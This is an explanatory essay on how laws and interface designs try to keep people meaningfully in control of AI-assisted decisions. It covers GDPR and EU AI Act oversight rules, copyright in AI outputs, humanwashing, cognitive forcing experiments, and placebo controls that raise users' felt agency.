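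Unlike most other rules on human decisions, US military planning doctrine has a requirement for the set of options. Courses of action should be *distinguishable*, meaning that each differs significantly from the others. Ten versions of one air strike from different bases might fail this test, as would ten plans to close the depot on different dates. The requirement was written for human staffs, and someone still has to apply it when an AI system produces a list in eight seconds.

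### Copyright in a selected output

Copyright law has a stricter test than any of these. Suppose the manager asks an image generator for a company logo and picks one of four versions. She has decided which logo the company will use, but in the United States she probably isn't its author.

The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. The Office reasoned that prompts mostly convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and that the system determines how to express them. In its view, revising a prompt many times doesn't change this, because each revision is like rolling the dice again. A person also doesn't become the author of an image by choosing it from several that she didn't control.

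The artist Jason Allen tested this position with a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen said he had entered at least 624 prompts, and he then edited the result. The Office refused to register the picture because he would not exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim, and he sued in 2024. His case shows a difficulty in the Office's position, because a person who writes hundreds of instructions and rejects hundreds of images may shape the final picture a great deal, even though she can't predict any single image.

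The U.S. Copyright Office still protects what people add to AI output: human-made material that remains visible in it, creative changes to it, and the creative selection and arrangement of several outputs. In 2023 it registered the text and arrangement of a comic book by Kris Kashtanova but not the individual AI-generated pictures. In January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had repeatedly marked parts of an AI-generated picture for the system to replace and chosen which replacements to keep. The difference between these cases is similar to the difference between choosing once from a list and steering through many rounds.

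Later court rulings have confirmed that an author must be human, but they have not settled how much the human must do. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case a year later. Other countries may apply a different standard. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture because the user had made creative choices through prompts and settings.

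### What each rule tests

| Rule | Human presence | Authority to refuse | Competence | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and its guidance | Required, with exceptions | Required | Required | Required |
| UK "meaningful human involvement" | Needed only for some decisions in advance, otherwise on request | Required by guidance | Required by guidance | Required |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
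| US directive on autonomous weapons | Not required for each attack | Depends on the weapon | Operators need training | Some human judgment, possibly well beforehand |
| US copyright | Required | Not sufficient | Not required | Required, over the expression itself |

The same manager could pass one of these tests and fail another. If she signs whatever the scores suggest but could have refused, the company may satisfy the AI Act and still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR. If she rejects two low scores after reading the files, her involvement is probably meaningful, but she is still not the author of the assistant's text.

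Even the tests of influence mostly apply after the system has produced something. None of them would reliably detect an omission, such as the manager never seeing a suggestion to offer the drivers shorter hours.

### Policies that legitimise bad systems

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that they assume people can do what the policies require, which nobody had properly tested. He also argued that such policies can do harm, because an agency may find it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm if it can promise that a person will check it, and may then blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his warning that these policies let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

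Evidence on biased hiring advice and dangerous commands supports Green's first point, although people do better in some settings than in others. His second point is about institutions, so experiments on individual reviewers can't establish it. That would require evidence that agencies adopted systems they would otherwise have rejected.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes Green's proposal to make institutional oversight the central mechanism instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that its plan for human oversight would work. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. Before using scores to dismiss anyone, the manager's company would have to test whether its managers catch bad ones.

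### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident, the required human can take the blame as the nearest operator, even if they had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged only the driver, the last person who could have prevented the crash. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault for neglecting her job, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the well-known danger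 that people stop paying attention when a machine usually performs well.

The manager could be in a similar position if one of the dismissed drivers sues and the company points to her signature. She may accept the blame, since people in the drone experiment felt about as responsible with two options as with six. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that in medicine both doctors and patients could take the blame for an AI's failures. Involving more people in a decision doesn't guarantee that whoever had control is held responsible.

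### Humanwashing

Companies can also publicize the human involvement they are required to have. *Humanwashing* compares vague claims about human oversight to "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. Wilson, Swana and their colleagues object in particular to the phrase "human in the loop". The phrase fit early work on remotely controlled machines, where sensors sent information to a person, whose instructions went back to the machine and changed what it did next. When an AI scores drivers, information comes from many places and usually nothing goes back to them, so "loop" is a poor description.

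The phrase also blurs the difference between receiving information and having control. A colleague who is "kept in the loop" gets copies of emails but usually doesn't have to act on them. If the company tells its drivers that a manager is in the loop, they may think she makes the decisions when she only receives the list.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues recommend asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. They suspect humanwashing when no effect is evident. These are sensible questions, but a missing effect, like a high approval rate, doesn't prove that the reviewer is inattentive. The paper offers a way to recognise humanwashing but doesn't measure how common it is among companies.

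Adding a person to a decision may not improve it. Vaccaro and colleagues combined more than a hundred studies and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together led to losses in tasks that involved making decisions and gains in tasks that involved creating content. When the AI was better than the person, the combination also tended to be less accurate than the AI alone. If accuracy were the only reason to require a human, that reason would weaken as AI systems improved.

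### Why a required human may still be worth having

Faas and colleagues list several reasons besides accuracy to require a human, including having a fallback when a system fails, ensuring accountability, and preserving human judgment in decisions that affect people's lives. These can justify the requirement even when the human rarely changes the result.

Accountability means that somebody has to explain the decision. If the manager knows she may have to defend each dismissal before a tribunal, she has a reason to open the files. This need not make her a moral crumple zone, because the law can also hold the company responsible. For instance, the duties in Article 22 of the GDPR fall on the organisation, not on the employee who reviews its decisions.

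A human can also hear an appeal. Suppose a driver explains that most of the complaints against him came from a month when the warehouse loaded the wrong sofas. The scores did not reflect this, so the reviewer now has information that the assistant lacked. Checking one driver's specific objection is also easier than looking for an unknown mistake among 20 names. But appeals help only people who know they can appeal and have the time and confidence to do so. They also come after the harm has begun, and a driver who wins his case may already have missed three months' rent.

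The third benefit is that a person can refuse. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction. The decision to retaliate was not his, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a different report. Still, an officer who had accepted thousands of earlier readings could be worth having for that one refusal. Petrov had grounds for doubt, since he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The manager has no such grounds for refusing if she has only a list of scores.

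Green's proposal is compatible with all of this, because a government can require a person who answers for decisions, hears appeals and can refuse, while also demanding evidence that the system is fit to use. If it would be wrong to let the scores alone choose which six drivers lose their jobs, it is still wrong when a manager signs off without opening the drivers' files.

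## Which ways of offering options give people more control

A manager who signs dismissal letters without opening the files has the right to refuse, but she needs a way of working in which her judgment affects the decision. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several, and each could change how much control people feel, how much their judgment influences the result, or how good the result is. One can improve without the others, so it matters which of them a study measured.

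### Asking the person first

The furniture manager could write down what she thinks before she reads the assistant's plans, so that her own first thought is the anchor. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents ask for the expert's assessment before giving their own, and people can do the same by noting which way they lean before they write a prompt.

Their trial didn't test this, but it suggests that a prior view protects people only partly, since analysts who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed. A written note would at least show the manager that she had changed her mind. She could then ask whether the assistant had told her something new or just sounded sure.

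People choosing among AI-generated options may do better to record their criteria than their favourite option. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. They weren't told that one human-written idea appeared in both rounds, and their ratings of it were only moderately consistent. One person's score out of 10 would have had to change by about 4.4 points for anyone to be confident that their opinion had really changed.

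The importance of each criterion to the researchers, such as originality or clarity, stayed much the same. They had also said beforehand how much each criterion mattered to them, and scores calculated from those statements predicted their overall ratings well. So if the manager writes "keeping next-day delivery matters more to me than the last £20,000 of savings", the note may still describe her priorities a month later, even if her ranking of the plans has shifted.

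Zhang and colleagues measured the consistency of people's judgments, not their control over an AI. They also estimated the importance of each criterion for the whole group, so individuals could have changed in opposite directions without affecting the average. Their results are still evidence against the easier remedy of having the assistant learn the manager's taste from her past choices. When they tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings, the ideas it picked for the second round seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once they accounted for the drift in people's standards.

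### Cognitive forcing

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Doctors and pilots used such steps, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", long before AI. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions on people choosing which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to request it. These steps made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than if they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. But people disliked the versions that worked best, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

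Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. In another experiment, people shown only part of the AI's solution relied on wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better still. Withholding information can leave people with less to check. *Who Does What?* (2026) adds that forcing can make automation bias worse in some settings, and that doctors can suffer "alert fatigue" when software interrupts them too often.

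*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on the kind of plan that coding agents and other assistants now write. The 214 participants worked on writing tasks, such as a report based on a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reading the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, and another answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both sets, and a fourth answered none.

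The questions about assumptions did the most to keep people from relying too heavily on the AI, and they did not make the task feel more demanding. Asking both sets of questions did not help further and may have done harm. But people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two sets by asking its users would have picked the less effective one.

These experiments measured how well people decided, mostly by whether they accepted bad output. They don't show who controls the choice when all the options are good.

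### Arguing for every option

The agent in the analysts' trial made the case for only one option at a time. Anthropic's researchers therefore propose that agents present the strongest case for each option. Turner suggests that analysts can already get something similar by giving an assistant standing instructions to make its choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

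If this works, the manager will see the reasons that matter to her even when the assistant would not have put them first. She might read that closing the depot saves the most, that an extra charge keeps both depots open, and that customers may accept the charge more readily than slower deliveries. She can then weigh these reasons by her own priorities.

Nobody has yet shown that two-sided presentation works for analysts like those in the trial. One reason to doubt it is that AI models can generate arguments for almost anything. In the experiments in *Who Does What?*, models produced explanations of similar quality for opposite decisions, often in the same or similar words. Both sides are therefore easy to produce, but a well-argued case is poor evidence that an option is good. If both cases sound equally strong, the manager may choose whichever came first.

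The cases would be more useful if she could check them. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. She can look up a claim like "Customers in two towns placed 3,100 next-day orders last year" in minutes, which she can't do with "Customers value speed."

Balanced presentation can also mislead. If one plan would break the lease and the other wouldn't, giving each a paragraph of equal length makes the bad plan seem reasonable. The assistant should still say when the facts settle a question, and keep balanced treatment for questions they leave open. Often the assistant will have to decide which questions are settled. Researchers could test whether balanced presentation gives people more control by repeating the trial with one-sided and two-sided agents and comparing the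 flip rates.

### Showing options that differ and options that were dropped

Even a fair argument about two plans leaves out other plans. An assistant could instead draft many plans, group them by what they would change, and show the best of each group. The manager can lose little this way. Suppose the assistant predicts that three ways of closing the depot would be worth 80, 78 and 77 points to her, the best delivery charge 70, and the best plan to reduce returns 65. The top three plans would all be closures, but a varied list would include the best closure, the delivery charge and the plan to reduce returns.

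If the assistant's predictions are right, she picks the 80-point plan from either list. If the assistant is wrong and she would value the returns plan at 90, she can choose it only from the varied list. The varied list is worse for her only if she would have preferred one of the closures it left out.

Few studies have tested such lists directly, but an experiment from before today's chatbots supports working on several ideas at once. In 2010 Steven Dow and colleagues had novice designers make web advertisements. Some got feedback after each draft, and others made several drafts before getting any. The second group's drafts were more varied, their final advertisements attracted more clicks, and their confidence in their own ability rose more. But the designers made the options themselves, which is a large part of what people give up when they pick from an AI's list.

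The assistant could also show what it filtered out. Glassman and colleagues describe an alternative to AI summaries that keeps every word of a document on the screen but fades the less important ones. They report that people read faster this way and understand just as much. If the software fades an important detail, the reader can still see it. By contrast, a second AI that looked for important omissions in a summary would make its own choices about what to flag, and someone would have to check those too.

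This evidence is about reading speed and comprehension. For a list of plans, the nearest equivalent would be to show each rejected plan in smaller type with the reason, such as "Reduce returned goods: rejected because savings are uncertain". The manager could overrule that reason in a few seconds. However, a document exists before anyone summarises it, while someone has to think of a plan first, so the assistant can't list plans it never considered.

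### Correcting assumptions before the AI generates anything

The assistant's plans depend on how it interpreted the request. It may have assumed that the number of returned goods was fixed and that customers would accept slower deliveries. If it showed these assumptions before making plans, the manager could correct them and so change every plan. The manager would then help frame the decision, which isn't possible when picking from a finished list.

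There is some evidence that people steer AI better when they can edit how it breaks down a task. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which dividing a data analysis into editable subgoals and assumptions made people better at checking and directing the result. Coding agents offer a simpler version. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's plan mode lets users edit the whole plan before anything happens, instead of approving dozens of actions one at a time. The company reports that users most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy.

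Wang and Pushkarna of Google DeepMind built a more elaborate version for creative work, which they describe in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*. If a user asks for a picture of a cat hosting a party, the system first shows a diagram of what it plans to include. Solid borders mark things the user mentioned, and dashed borders mark things the system added, such as a patio. The system also asks questions with three to five possible answers each, plus a "You Decide" button that leaves the choice to the AI. The user can change any of this before the system makes the picture.

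Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried the tool for 30 minutes. They rated its effect on a scale from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), where 3 meant no change. The averages were 4.1 for sense of agency and 3.9 for control, but 3.2 for ownership and 2.8 for authorship. All eight said the questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools. One designer said the questions exposed things they hadn't thought through.

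Another participant felt no ownership of the final product. The system had offered options at every step, and by the end the participant no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted. Questions about a user's assumptions can also be a set of options that someone else wrote.

With eight participants and no comparison group, the study can only suggest ideas for larger ones. Wang and Pushkarna chose to measure feelings, arguing that how much agency someone feels can't be calculated from how the user and the AI divided the work. They did not measure whether the pictures were better or closer to what people intended. A later study could generate one picture with the user's corrections and one without, then ask the user which is which. If people couldn't tell, the corrections would have added to their sense of agency without giving them much influence.

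### Adding the egg

A novelist in another study illustrated how this could happen with a story about pancake mix. He said that people in the 1950s disliked mix that needed only water because using it felt like cheating, so the makers told them to add an egg. The mix didn't need one, but adding it made the pancakes feel homemade. The story, which is more often told about cake mix, is partly a legend, since fresh eggs also made a better cake. But a small contribution may still make people feel a product is theirs while changing it very little.

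Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed the novelist and 17 other writers for *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*. Each writer spent 15 minutes with one of three AI writing systems, which worked in nearly the same way but looked different. One resembled a chat partner and another a magic quill. The third, which the novelist used, had menus for tone and style and sliders for "creativity" and "verbosity", but none of these controls did anything.

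Some of the six people who used the third system nevertheless felt more in control because of the sliders. One said that being able to adjust the settings made users more confident. Another turned both sliders down halfway through and reported seeing no difference. Six people are too few to show how common either reaction is, but the interviews show that a control can increase someone's sense of agency without affecting the text.

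An AI assistant could give the manager choices that don't affect whether the depot closes. It might let her name the depot plan, choose the closing date from a two-week range, or pick which of two paragraphs opens the announcement. She would probably feel more attached to the plan because she had worked on it.

This can happen without any company intending it. Suppose a company tests two versions of its assistant and keeps whichever makes users feel more in control. Version A adds some satisfying but trivial choices. Version B asks the manager to state her priorities, then points out that her favourite plan conflicts with them. B gives her more influence, but it is slower and reminds her of what she hasn't considered, so the company may well keep A. After many such tests, users would feel more and more that their decisions were their own while having less and less effect on them. Anthropic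 found the same weakness in thumbs-up ratings of real conversations.

People's feelings about a tool still matter, because they abandon tools that frustrate them, and real influence often does make them feel more ownership. But to find out whether a control affects the result or only makes people feel involved, a company has to remove it or change its setting and compare the results.

### When the costs are worth paying

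Most of these remedies take time, and people resent compulsory ones. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) gives an idea of how large these drawbacks are. Participants answered questions with no AI, with an optional chatbot, or with a chatbot they had to message at least once before answering.

| Access to the chatbot | Median time | Finished attentively |
|---|---|---|
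| None | 5 min 59 s | 94% |
| Optional | 7 min 20 s | 83% |
| Compulsory | 9 min 49 s | 70% |

The compulsory step made people consult an AI rather than think for themselves first, so the figures are only a rough guide to the drawbacks of forcing people to think first. They also show how studies of forcing steps could mislead researchers. If impatient people drop out, a step may look more effective among those who remain than it would be in an office where everyone has to use it.

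Whether a forcing step is worthwhile depends mainly on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose the step takes the manager four minutes, her time is worth £1 a minute, 5% of the assistant's plans have a serious flaw, and the step helps her catch an extra fifth of those. For every 100 plans, she then spends £400 of her time and catches one more flawed plan. That is far too much for suggested replies to routine emails, but very little to avoid a bad depot closure that would lose £50,000 of business. The calculation leaves out the sound plans she might now reject, and losing those could cost more than she saves by catching flaws.

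The extra effort of giving a manager more control is easier to justify when the decision is hard to reverse, depends on values, or involves information the manager has and the assistant lacks. It is harder to justify when there is a right answer that the assistant usually finds. KIberblick reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues want teams to agree in advance which decisions need a person's own judgment and to set time aside for them. At the furniture company, the depot closure and the dismissals would need that judgment, but the order in which 40 vans leave the yard probably wouldn't.

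Software could also make this choice. *Judge first, then ask* mentions work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2026) on systems that learn when to show people an answer, when to show part of it and when to withhold it. Such a system could spare the manager many pointless interruptions. But it would also determine which questions she thinks about for herself, so she should be able to see and change the rule it follows.
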